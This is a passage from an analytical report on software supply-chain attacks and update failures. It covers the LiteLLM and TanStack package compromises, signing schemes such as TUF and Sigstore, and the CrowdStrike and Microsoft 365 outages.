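The number of victims could be higher or lower than PyPI's 119,000 downloads. Repeated automatic downloads inflate the count, as they do on Hugging Face, while a company's mirror may download a package once and pass it on to hundreds of machines. Installing version 1.82.7 also did no harm unless something loaded the gateway code. PyPI has not published how many different machines or companies were behind the downloads.

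The figures for organisations come from different evidence. In August 2026 CloudSEK, a threat-intelligence company, published an estimate based on files the attackers had captured. Hudson Rock (2026) counted the files in an archive of stolen data it had obtained, and SOCRadar studied dated records for individual organisations.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 119,000 | Downloads of the two malicious LiteLLM versions | PyPI |
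| 433,909 | Files in the stolen archive | Hudson Rock |
| 118,829 | Sets of data from build machines that it could attribute | Hudson Rock |
| Over 2,500 | Companies that may have been exposed | CloudSEK |
| 2,188 | Organisations with dated records | SOCRadar |
| 103 | Those with no record before 24 March | Calculated from SOCRadar's figures |

CloudSEK's headline also reported 434,000 "pipelines potentially exposed". Hudson Rock's archive contains almost exactly that many files, and *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the 434,000 as captured files. One pipeline can produce many files, so the number of pipelines is probably much smaller. CloudSEK warns that its totals show possible exposure and don't prove that attackers broke into every company on the list.

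The more serious problem is that the estimate became known as the number of victims of the LiteLLM attack. SOCRadar found that 2,085 of its 2,188 organisations (95%) were already in the data by the end of 23 March, before the malicious LiteLLM packages existed. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the attackers published the malicious version of Trivy. Most of these organisations must therefore have lost their data through Trivy or another tool that the group had compromised. SecurityWeek reported on 12 August that the LiteLLM attack had affected over 2,500 organisations, and two days later ran a new headline that attributed the figure to the Trivy attack.

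How many organisations lost secrets through LiteLLM is still unknown. The remaining 103 can't be taken as the total either, because some of them may also have been hit through Trivy, and some of the 2,085 may have installed LiteLLM later. The archive could also be incomplete, since the LiteLLM malware sent what it stole to a different address from the Trivy malware.

The attackers mostly stole secrets other than AI keys. SOCRadar recorded 157 organisations with an exposed OpenAI key, 321 with an exposed Amazon cloud key and 481 with exposed private keys of various kinds. Some had also exposed credentials for publishing their own packages, which the attackers could use to take over more update channels.

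### The named victims

Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, is the best-known company to link a breach to LiteLLM. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). In early April 2026, Mercor confirmed a security incident and said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack (Smalley, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*).

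It is less clear what the thieves took. Lapsus$, a separate extortion gang, claimed to have Mercor's data and posted samples that appeared to include internal messages and support tickets. Smalley puts the claimed haul at hundreds of gigabytes, while SecurityWeek reported four terabytes. SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* notes that nobody has explained how Lapsus$ got the data if TeamPCP carried out the original attack. Fortune covered reports, unconfirmed at the time, that the breach had exposed secret projects of Mercor's customers. Mercor declined to say whether anyone had accessed customers' data.

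The business consequences of the breach are better documented. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to a WIRED report summarised in Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, and other AI companies were reconsidering theirs. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July Mercor was still in talks that would double its valuation to $20 billion.

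The evidence about the European Commission is firmer, but it concerns the Trivy stage. CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU's institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers used the Trivy compromise to get into one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. SOCRadar reports that they stole about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

### How often does this happen?

TeamPCP went on to compromise telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, on 27 March, and SOCRadar lists later attacks on software from Bitwarden, TanStack and the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attack that reached Mistral's Python package, in May 2026, spread malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of through the package.

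Vanderlee and Carrera cite a count by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, in which the number of malicious open-source packages rose by 1,444% from 2024 to 2025. The security company Kaspersky, quoted by Business Standard, found an increase of only 37% over the same period, from 14,197 to 19,484. The gap is so large that the two organizations must be counting different things, and neither percentage is a good guide to how fast the danger is growing. Both counts also include malicious packages of every kind, and most malware on PyPI comes in newly created packages, so the figures are of little use for judging how often attackers take over an established one.

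Vanderlee and Carrera say with high confidence that attacks on a commercial vendor's own source code or update system, like the one on SolarWinds, remain rare. They describe only a handful of cases from 2025 and early 2026, most of them espionage aimed at a few chosen targets. From June to December 2025, attackers controlled the servers that delivered updates for the text editor Notepad++, and Google saw affected organisations in South Korea and France. In one case of theft, North Korean attackers altered the software of a single cryptocurrency supplier and stole about $1.4 billion from one of its customers.

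Some of this rarity may be due to attacks that nobody has found yet. Vanderlee and Carrera observe that people usually discover malicious open-source packages much sooner than attacks on a vendor. The malicious LiteLLM packages lasted hours, while the Notepad++ attack lasted months. Fewer people have a chance to notice an attack when the attacker selects victims carefully.

The retailer's gateway, serving software and test tools all come from PyPI, where attackers have repeatedly taken over real packages. Its hosted model comes through the provider's own systems, and attacks on that kind of channel are rarer. None of these sources gives a yearly probability for either kind of channel that could replace the 1% used in the earlier calculations. An average over all PyPI packages would be of little use anyway, because attackers look for the few that give them access to many others.

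## What do signatures and provenance records protect against?

To sign a file, a program computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes, and uses a private key to turn the hash into a digital signature. The user's installer recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed this exact file, and no mirror, registry or intruder on the network has changed it since.

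A valid signature doesn't guarantee that an update is safe. Someone who steals the signing key can produce valid signatures. A developer can unknowingly sign malicious code, as happened at SolarWinds. An old release with a known security hole still has a valid signature. The user also needs the right public key, because anyone who can replace that key can also substitute a file that passes the check.

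PyPI's first attempt at signing failed because of the last problem. For years the registry accepted signatures made with PGP, an old system in which each developer manages a personal key. Stufft (2023), in *Removing PGP from PyPI*, reported that an audit could meaningfully verify only 36% of the keys developers had recently used, and PyPI dropped the feature.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for update systems that assumes attackers will eventually steal some of the signing keys. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues described it in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010). In *A Look in the Mirror* (2008), Cappos, Samuel and colleagues had already shown why signed packages were not enough. They rented a server, invented a company to run it, and got five popular Linux distributions to list it as an official mirror. Such a mirror can't forge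 a signed package, but it can keep serving an old one with a known vulnerability.

TUF divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

- The root role signs a list of the keys that count for every role and the number of signatures each role needs. The installer comes with the first list built in, and accepts a new list only if enough holders of the old root keys have signed it.
- The targets role signs a list of the available files, with the hash and length of each. It can delegate part of the job, so that LiteLLM's developers, for example, could sign for LiteLLM and for nothing else.
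- The snapshot role signs a list of the current version number of every targets list. The 2010 paper called this the release role.
- The timestamp role signs a short statement of which snapshot is the newest. The statement soon expires, and a machine signs a new one automatically.

An installer that follows TUF first updates its list of root keys. It then fetches the timestamp and checks that it hasn't expired. Next, it fetches the snapshot that the timestamp names, compares the version numbers with those it saw last time, and fetches the matching targets lists. It downloads the file only after these steps succeed, then compares the file's hash with the one in the targets list. If any step fails, it installs nothing.

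| Attack | What the attacker does | What stops it | Keys the attacker would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary replacement | Serves a malicious file under the real name | The hash in the targets list | Targets, snapshot and timestamp |
| Return to an old version | Serves an old release with a known hole | Version numbers, which may only go up | Snapshot and timestamp, and a machine that has not seen the newer version |
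| Withholding of new versions | Keeps repeating an old answer | The expiry date on the timestamp | Timestamp |
| Mixing of versions | Combines files that never belonged together | The snapshot's list of which versions go together | Snapshot and timestamp |

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to stay on a connected machine that signs all the time. It is also the least useful to a thief, who could hide new releases for a while but couldn't issue one. The root keys determine which keys installers trust, and their holders keep them offline. If someone steals a lower key, the root holders sign a new list without it, and each installer stops trusting the stolen key the next time it updates.

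TUF was designed to protect against a break-in at a registry or mirror, and it does that well. It doesn't protect against a bad release signed by the people or machines entitled to sign it. Adoption has also been slow. PyPI's developers accepted a plan to use TUF in 2020 and had not finished the work five years later.

### Two keys out of three

TUF allows any role to require several signatures. Suppose three people each hold a key, and each key independently has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. If one signature is enough, the chance that a thief can sign is about 3%, which is worse than with a single key. If a release needs two signatures, a thief has to steal at least two keys, and the chance falls to about 0.03% (3p²(1−p) + p³, where p = 1%).

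Requiring all three signatures would lower the risk of theft to 0.0001%. But people also lose keys, and if each holder has a 1% chance of losing theirs in a given year, the project has about a 3% chance of being unable to sign anything that year. If only two of the three signatures were required, the project could still sign after losing one key, and the chance of being unable to sign would again be 0.03%.

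All of this depends on the thefts being independent. Suppose a tenth of the risk to each key comes from one event that exposes all three, such as a break-in at a service that every holder uses. Each key still has a 1% chance of being stolen, but the chance of losing two or more rises to about 0.12%, four times as high as before. Most of that risk comes from the shared event, so adding more keyholders who use the same service would hardly help.

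### Signing without keeping a key

Sigstore, a free public service, removes the need to guard a private key for years. A build pipeline that uses it goes through these steps:

1. The pipeline asks the company that hosts it, often GitHub, for an identity token. The token lasts a few minutes and names the repository and the workflow (the file of build instructions) that is running.
2. It creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one to Sigstore with the token.
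3. Sigstore returns a certificate that links the key to that workflow and is valid for ten minutes.
4. The pipeline signs the release, enters the signature in a public log and throws the private key away.

A user later checks that the certificate names the expected workflow and that the signature is in the log. The log is built as a tree of hashes, so its operator can't secretly change or remove an old entry, and proving that an entry is in a log of a billion takes only about 30 hashes. Project owners who check the log can notice signatures they didn't make, but the log can't prevent false signatures.

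Registries such as PyPI and npm use the same identity tokens for uploads, a method called trusted publishing. A project tells the registry which workflow may publish, and the registry accepts a short-lived token from that workflow instead of a permanent one.

### Records of where a release came from

A provenance record is a signed statement of which source and build pipeline produced a release. SLSA grades the builds behind these records. Level 1 requires that a record exist, Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to produce and sign it, and Level 3 also requires the platform to keep builds from interfering with each other and to keep the signing keys away from the build's own steps.

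npm introduced provenance records in 2023 and PyPI followed in November 2024, both using Sigstore. They are optional, and most files that developers uploaded to PyPI in 2025 had none.

Signatures and provenance records can be very effective against a stolen publishing credential. AutoDoc Security Notes (2026) points out that real releases of axios came through a pipeline with provenance, while the attackers in March published malicious versions by hand with a stolen token, so those versions had no provenance record. An installer that required one would have rejected them. The same check could have stopped the malicious March release of LiteLLM, if the project had been publishing provenance by then and its developers are right that the attackers bypassed the build. But an installer that treats the record as optional will accept a release without one.

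Reproducible builds serve a different purpose, letting people check whether a release matches its source code. Developers remove everything that varies from one build to the next, such as dates and the order of files, so that anyone who builds the same source gets the same bytes. Someone on a separate machine can then rebuild a release and compare hashes. The Debian project, which makes a version of Linux, has worked on this for more than a decade and can reproduce the large majority of its packages. An independent rebuild would expose an attack like the one on SolarWinds unless the attacker had also broken into the second build machine. It wouldn't expose malicious code in the source, such as the changes an attacker made to PHP, because every rebuild would include them.

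### Signing model files

A model is usually a folder of files, so signing tools hash each file and sign the list of hashes. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of such a tool, which works with Sigstore or ordinary keys. The signature covers the tokenizer and chat template as well as the weights, so replacing the template alone invalidates the signature.

Model hubs have adopted signing more slowly than package registries. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025. Hugging Face lets publishers sign the changes they make to a model's page, but a normal download doesn't require a signature, so the retailer could require signed models only from publishers who provide them. A valid signature would still not make a dangerous file safe to load.

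When lmstudio-community converts a developer's model into a GGUF file, the bytes change and the developer's signature no longer matches. The converter can sign the new file, but this shows only who converted it. A provenance record could link the two files, and someone else could repeat the conversion to check the record. In practice, nobody can check the original weights this way, because repeating the training would be very expensive and would often produce slightly different weights. Customers of hosted models never receive a file, so they have nothing to check.

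### Malicious packages with valid records

TanStack is a family of free JavaScript packages for building websites, and one of them, react-router, has over 12 million downloads a week. On 11 May 2026, an attacker released 84 malicious versions across 42 of these packages in six minutes, and every version had a valid provenance record.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the project's post-mortem, which describes three weaknesses that the attacker combined. The attacker first proposed a change to TanStack's code from an outside copy of it. GitHub normally keeps a project's secrets away from such proposals, but TanStack had a workflow that ran on them with the project's own privileges. This let the attacker plant files in the pipeline's cache, which stores data for reuse in later runs. When a real release run loaded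 the cache, the attacker's code started within that run, read the identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish to npm.

The certificates on these packages attested that the build ran on the main branch of TanStack's own repository (Patch Day Alert, 2026), which was true. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026) quotes TanStack as saying that "the npm publish workflow itself was not compromised". This is right only in the narrow sense that the attacker didn't edit the workflow's instructions. Malicious code was still running in a process that had permission to publish, and the distinction makes no difference to a user.

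The records were valid at SLSA's Level 3, according to the security company StepSecurity. Yet SLSA's Level 3 requirements forbid one build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, which is what happened here. The pipeline apparently fell short of the level stated in its records, and a user who checked them had no way to tell.

Short-lived credentials did not help either. They protect against someone who copies a token and uses it weeks later, but this attacker was already inside the pipeline when GitHub issued the token and needed it for only six minutes.

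People and programs that examined the packages themselves found the attack quickly. A scanner run by the security company Socket flagged each malicious version within six minutes of its release, according to IT-Administrator's *Hunderte npm- und PyPI-Pakete mit Malware infiziert*. Each version contained a new 2.3-megabyte file deliberately made hard to read. An outside researcher filed a detailed report after about 20 minutes. TanStack had no alert for unexpected releases and acknowledged in its post-mortem, quoted by devtake, that "We need monitoring on our own publishes."

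An independent rebuild could also have exposed the extra file, if it had started from clean source rather than the poisoned cache. But a rebuild takes time, and the packages were available to download from npm immediately.

The stolen credentials caused trouble for months. On some developers' machines, the malware checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked and could try to delete the user's files if the token had been cancelled. This made cancelling a stolen token, the normal response to a theft, risky. In September, the security company CrowdSec said someone had used a token linked to the attack to copy about 170 of its private repositories from a former employee's account, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026). The method also worked again in August. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised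 in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of another npm package, all with valid provenance.

### LiteLLM's second malicious release

LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process after the March attack. Dholakia and Jaff wrote at the time that they wanted releases to be safe even if someone stole the credentials for PyPI or the project's container registry. LiteLLM reported that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026.

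*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), written by LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers, traces the attack to 27 May. That day, someone at the company put a configuration file in a public repository, and the file contained the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. The developers noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

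On 10 October, more than four months later, an attacker used the key to enter the agent system. The system held a GitHub token so that agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had unrestricted permissions. GitHub doesn't ask the holder of such a token for a second proof of identity. The attacker could now run programs in LiteLLM's pipelines, and did so to collect more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

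Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports LiteLLM's first-day view that the attacker probably came in through a recently patched flaw and found the tokens in log files. Jensen and Wang say some of LiteLLM's early statements turned out to be wrong or incomplete, so their account is better.

IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM: Gekaperte Pipeline verteilt Schadcode* lists most of the protections LiteLLM had added since March. The attacker got past each of them:

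| Protection | What happened in October |
|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials for PyPI | The pipeline obtained them as usual |
| Signed container images | The pipeline signed the malicious image |
| Container tags that nobody can move | The attacker published a new version, and "latest" moved to it |
| Restricted approval for changes to the release repository | Blocked the first attempt, until the attacker used the owner's token to switch it off |
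| Approval of each release by an account tied to one device in the office | LiteLLM had relaxed this days earlier, so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes |

With the restrictions off, the attacker pointed the pipeline at a repository called "Berri-AI/litellm", which differs from the real "BerriAI/litellm" only by a hyphen. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

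Requiring two engineers is a threshold of two, and the earlier calculation shows why it failed. The two token thefts weren't independent, because the owner's token gave the attacker access to the pipelines where the engineers' tokens were. Jensen and Wang add that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the two-person rule, and they think the attacker used separate accounts mainly to avoid attention. With TUF, the user's installer counts the signatures, so no GitHub account could have lowered the number required. That would have helped only if the people signing had noticed something wrong with the release.

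The signing key had a related weakness. One of the commands LiteLLM gave users for checking an image fetched the public key from LiteLLM's own GitHub repository. An attacker with the owner's token might also have been able to replace the key, though this turned out to be unnecessary. TUF's root role is meant to prevent this kind of substitution.

Anyone who compared the release with its source could still have found evidence of the attack. The build record for the container image named the repository with the extra hyphen. A person could easily overlook that, but a program that compared the name with the expected one would have rejected the image. The official source code for version 1.107.0 was also clean, so an independent rebuild would have produced a different package. Provenance was therefore more useful here than in the TanStack attack, where the records named the right repository.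 The check would have to be automatic, though, because people won't read the build record for every package. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) cites a Bloom Security finding that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer.

The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because the developers first had to wake the people with access to that registry. The security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 PyPI downloads, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). As in March, the download count doesn't show how many organisations lost anything. Paying customers who got LiteLLM from its private registry were not affected.

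Afterwards LiteLLM temporarily removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation and began cancelling all its tokens. It replaced its image signing key on 23 October, and on 15 November it announced that it had stopped using a stored key and moved to Sigstore's short-lived ones. Short-lived keys are sensible, but they would probably not have stopped the October attack. The December release notes, collected in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), tell users to check that the certificate names the release workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository. The attacker had changed that repository, and if they did so on the main branch, the malicious image would have passed this check.

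The simplest remedies had little to do with signing. Cancelling the key in May would have closed this route, and a token with fewer rights would have given the attacker far less access.

### Is the signing service a common point of failure?

npm, PyPI and LiteLLM now all depend on Sigstore, and tools for signing models can use it as well. Someone who took control of its certificate authority could issue certificates in the name of any project. The retailer's gateway, serving software and model files might all pass their checks and all be false.

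A flaw in npm's trusted publishing, another shared service, shows that the worry is realistic. Bloom Security found that npm recognised a trusted repository by its name rather than its permanent ID number, so someone who got hold of the name could publish the package without stealing any credential. Adebayo reports that more than 1,500 packages with over 10 million downloads between them were vulnerable. GitHub, which owns npm, fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it. One mistake had left all of these packages exposed until a single fix protected them.

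Sigstore's defenders answer that the alternative is for thousands of developers to each look after their own key, which worked badly when PyPI used PGP. They add that Sigstore distributes its own keys through TUF, and that three of the five people who hold the root keys must sign any change. If each key had an independent 1% chance of being stolen, the chance of thieves getting three of the five would be about 0.001%. An attacker with a false certificate would also still need a way to upload to the registry. The log would publicly record any certificate that the authority issued, unless the attacker had taken over the log too.

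This is a good reply to the fear of a quiet takeover at Sigstore, but the log helps only if somebody watches it. TanStack wasn't watching its own releases, and smaller projects are even less likely to watch theirs. The reply also leaves out GitHub, which supplies the identity tokens for many of these signatures. In both the TanStack and LiteLLM attacks, Sigstore or the signing key worked as intended, but the attacker had gained control of what ran on GitHub.

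During a Sigstore outage, users can generally still check existing signatures, because the proof comes with the file. But a project that needs a new certificate can't get one, even for an urgent security fix. Its developers would have to wait, or publish without a signature and ask their users to switch off the check.

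## How does a well-meant update cause a widespread failure?

Signatures and provenance records don't protect against mistakes in updates that the real developers chose to release. Such mistakes are common, and many come in updates meant to fix something.

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens by sampling fixes to released versions of Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were wrong and affected users. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a summary of the study for programmers, reports that nearly half of the wrong fixes could cause serious problems such as crashes, corrupted data or security holes.

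A wrong fix may leave part of the old bug in place without breaking anything else, so the share of fixes that are wrong doesn't show how often a fix breaks something that worked. *Incorrect bug fixes* quotes an estimate by Capers Jones, who writes about software quality, that about 7% of repairs contain a new defect. In very complex and badly structured programs, the share can exceed 20%. If 7% is right and defects are independent, an operator who installs ten fixes has a 52% chance of receiving at least one new defect. Many of those defects will never matter to that operator.

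Developers had the most difficulty with concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. Yin and colleagues found that 39% of the fixes for these bugs were wrong, and that 27% of all wrong fixes came from people who had never worked on the files involved. Time pressure also contributes, as does the tendency of developers and testers to check only that the reported bug is gone. These findings come from operating systems in 2011 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to a gateway or a model server today.

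In October 2026, security patches for three versions of Windows Server stopped some customers from creating virtual machines from templates, according to Microsoft's *Windows Server October 2026 monthly security updates impact SCVMM environments* (2026). The patches also caused a fault that appeared only on computers with AMD processors, so tests on other processors would not have revealed it.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

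CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, uses a sensor on customers' computers to watch for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Windows can close an ordinary program that makes a memory error, but the same error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the two update channels the sensor had in July 2024. The first carried new versions of the sensor itself, which went to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could install the newest version or stay one or two versions behind. The second carried small data files listing patterns of behaviour for the sensor to look for, so that CrowdStrike could respond to a new kind of attack without changing the program. CrowdStrike did not stage the rollout of these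 files, and customers could not control when they arrived.

The fault began in February 2024 with version 7.11 of the sensor, which introduced a new type of pattern. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Any pattern that used the 21st field would make the sensor read past the end of the list of values, into unrelated memory.

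For almost five months, no pattern required the sensor to look at the missing 21st value. CrowdStrike's automated tests and the first four patterns it released all had a wildcard in the 21st field, and a wildcard matches anything.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike prepared two more patterns, one of which had a real condition in the 21st field. An automatic validator passed both because they had the number of fields in the definition, but it didn't check how many values the sensor would supply. CrowdStrike relied on the validator and on earlier successes with such patterns, and released the file at 04:09 UTC. On each Windows computer that received the file, the sensor looked for a missing 21st value the next time it used the pattern, and the computer crashed.

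CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected. The withdrawal protected Windows computers that hadn't yet connected, but it couldn't repair those that had already crashed. About 99% of the usual number of sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days later.

Several fairly simple checks would have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike could have counted the inputs when it built the sensor, made the sensor check the length of its list before reading, or tested the 21st field with something other than a wildcard. Loading the new file on a single Windows computer first would also have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike has since added all these kinds of checks. It also now releases pattern files in stages and lets customers choose when they receive them.

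Even without those checks, a staged rollout would have limited the damage. Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of computers and waited an hour. If those computers were typical, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and CrowdStrike would have seen them go offline.

As CrowdStrike stresses, the file was configuration data, not code. This probably explains why it went through fewer tests than a new sensor would have. But a data file can still make a program follow an execution path it has never followed before, and this one crashed customers' computers.

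AI systems depend on files of this kind too. The LiteLLM gateway uses a list of models and their prices, and on 27 January 2026 its developers added a badly formed entry to that list. According to LiteLLM, the gateway switched to an older copy stored with the program, so requests kept working and users lost only cost tracking for newer models. The developers corrected the list after about 20 minutes. The mistake was broadly similar to CrowdStrike's, but the gateway had a backup to use when it couldn't read the file. Running an older version of LiteLLM did not protect users from the bad list.

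### The fix that ran for three months

Microsoft 365 provides email, documents, meetings and chat to organisations that pay for more than 450 million users. On 12 November 2026, most users of its email service, Exchange Online, lost access to their email, many for most of a day. *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* (Kehoe, 2026) counts 7.7 million user reports in 60 hours, with at least 1,000 from each of more than 90 countries and territories.

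IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that British hospitals cancelled operations and that the consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated the losses at about $7 billion. The outage also affected AI systems that were otherwise working normally. OpenAI and Anthropic offer connectors that let their assistants read a user's Microsoft 365 mail and calendar, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that both connectors returned errors.

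The fault came from a fix written specifically for Microsoft 365's gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them on to the right service. These servers are unrelated to AI gateways such as LiteLLM, though they do a comparable job. Microsoft began installing the fix in July 2026. ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reprints in full an account by Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of the product. He writes that the staged rollout took several weeks and showed no problems, and that the fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

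The defect was lock contention. Programs use a lock so that only one task at a time can change something they share, while the other tasks wait. A processor with more cores runs more tasks at once, so more of them can be waiting for the same lock. Newer and more powerful servers were therefore more likely to fail, but Microsoft had run its load tests mostly on weaker servers with fewer cores, and with a different mix of traffic. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that on a busy modern server, the queue of waiting tasks could grow until it exhausted the processor and memory.

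On 12 November, three conditions came together:

- At 01:07 UTC, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, the chat and meetings service, onto the gateway that also served Exchange Online. Teknófilo's *Por qué cayó Microsoft 365* traces this to a routing problem in the eastern United States.
- Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was offline. Lamanna blamed an unrelated issue from the day before, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published four days after his account, gives planned maintenance as the reason. The final report is probably right, since Microsoft had had longer to investigate.
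- North American traffic reached its daily peak about 15 hours after the Teams move.

Microsoft considers this combination within normal limits and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect. A system can cope with each condition alone and still fail when they coincide. Suppose, for example, that 100 servers share 7,000 requests a second at the daily peak, and the defect makes a server stop responding when it receives more than 90 a second. Teams adds 700 requests a second.

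| Situation at the daily peak | Servers working | Requests per second | Requests per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 100 | 7,000 | 70.0 |
| With Teams traffic | 100 | 7,700 | 77.0 |
| With 14 servers offline | 86 | 7,000 | 81.4 |
| With both | 86 | 7,700 | 89.5 |
| With both, after one more server fails | 85 | 7,700 | 90.6 |

In the last row, every server that still works is above its limit. One ordinary hardware fault would bring them all down. The servers without the defect would easily survive the same day if each could handle 120 requests a second.

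### How redirection spread the failure

When one of Microsoft's servers stops responding, a traffic system sends its users to working servers, which normally keeps a single fault from interrupting anyone. On 12 November, the other servers had the same defect, and every redirected connection brought them closer to failing too. Spare servers don't help much against a flaw they all share, as Geer and colleagues had argued about Windows computers in 2003.

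More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in less than two hours. If all the traffic had shifted to the remaining 20%, each of those servers would have faced five times its usual load.

Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) traces the spread of Microsoft's failure using traffic records from many broadband providers. Exchange traffic collapsed first in Santiago and Chicago, at 17:33 and 17:34 UTC. Most of the United States and Canada followed within eight minutes, and traffic had also collapsed in London, Brazil and India by 17:52. After an hour, Exchange traffic was down 84% worldwide.

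Microsoft puts the start of the outage at 16:20, more than an hour earlier than Infoblox does. According to Kehoe, user reports in the United States began to climb at about 17:30, which supports Infoblox's time for the main collapse. The first failures may have been too few to notice from outside.

It is also unclear what the 80% figure covers. Lamanna applies it to the whole fleet, while El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which summarises the final report, applies it to North America. The traffic records do show that users on other continents lost their email too.

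Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of units, grouped by region, with barriers meant to stop a failure from spreading between them. Lamanna says the barriers failed "due to a separate issue" but doesn't describe it. This second fault had gone unnoticed because nothing had tested the barriers this severely before.

Microsoft also had some real diversity because its two gateway systems had different designs. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved away from the failing gateway, and Infoblox found that their traffic followed its normal daily pattern. Exchange Online couldn't move all its connections to another route, so it stayed down. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a second channel helps only if it can replace the first.

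The same arrangement had also helped cause the outage. When Teams left the other gateway that morning, the move protected Teams but put extra load on everything that shared its new gateway. Something similar could happen with hosted models if a large provider failed and thousands of AI gateways switched to the same second provider within a few minutes. That provider would face a surge that none of its new customers had planned for. Customers can't easily test for this in advance, because each can test only its own switch.

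### Why recovery took a day

Microsoft's engineers first had to find the cause. It took them until 19:20 UTC, three hours after the official start, to establish that they were short of working servers and weren't facing a surge in traffic. They also had little reason to suspect the change that caused the failure, because it had run everywhere since the summer. In its first public explanation, Microsoft blamed an earlier upgrade of network capacity.

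Microsoft can normally undo an update by returning servers to their previous version or by turning off a single change with a feature flag, a switch built into the program. Lamanna says neither method could quickly reverse a change several months old. He doesn't explain why, but going back to the version from early July would presumably have removed every later change too. The engineers instead wrote a new update that restored the old behaviour of the faulty part.

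Restarting the servers was also not enough. Email programs on millions of computers and phones had been trying to reconnect for hours, and each server that came back received so many waiting requests that it stopped again. Infoblox measured connection attempts as much as 68% above normal for the time of day, while responses were about 73% below normal. Researchers call this a metastable failure. Retries alone can keep such a system down even after the original fault is gone.

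According to El Cronista, engineers took each server out of service, restarted it, installed the update, restarted it again and returned it to the pool. They worked on large groups, sometimes more than half of a region at once, so that enough capacity would return together to handle the backlog. The first servers returned to their old behaviour at 07:20 UTC on 13 November. Exchange traffic began to recover four hours later, and Microsoft gives 16:10 as the end of the outage. It found no permanently lost business messages, partly because it had extended the time undelivered mail could wait from 24 to 48 hours.

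Recovery from the CrowdStrike failure had taken almost the opposite course:

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Microsoft 365, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | None for this type of file | Several weeks, with no problems seen |
| Time from release to failure | Minutes | More than three months |
| Time from failure to first reversal | 78 minutes | 15 hours |
| Time until service was nearly normal | About ten days | About one day |
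| Who had to make the repairs | Customers, on their own computers | Microsoft, on its servers |

CrowdStrike could identify the bad file quickly because the crashes began as soon as it went out. Its customers then had to repair their computers themselves. Microsoft took far longer to find and reverse the fault, but it controlled all the affected servers and could repair them in bulk.

### What a staged rollout can find

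A staged rollout works well when an update fails quickly, on ordinary machines, in a way that somebody notices. The CrowdStrike file met all three conditions, but Microsoft's fix met none, and a somewhat slower rollout would probably not have changed that.

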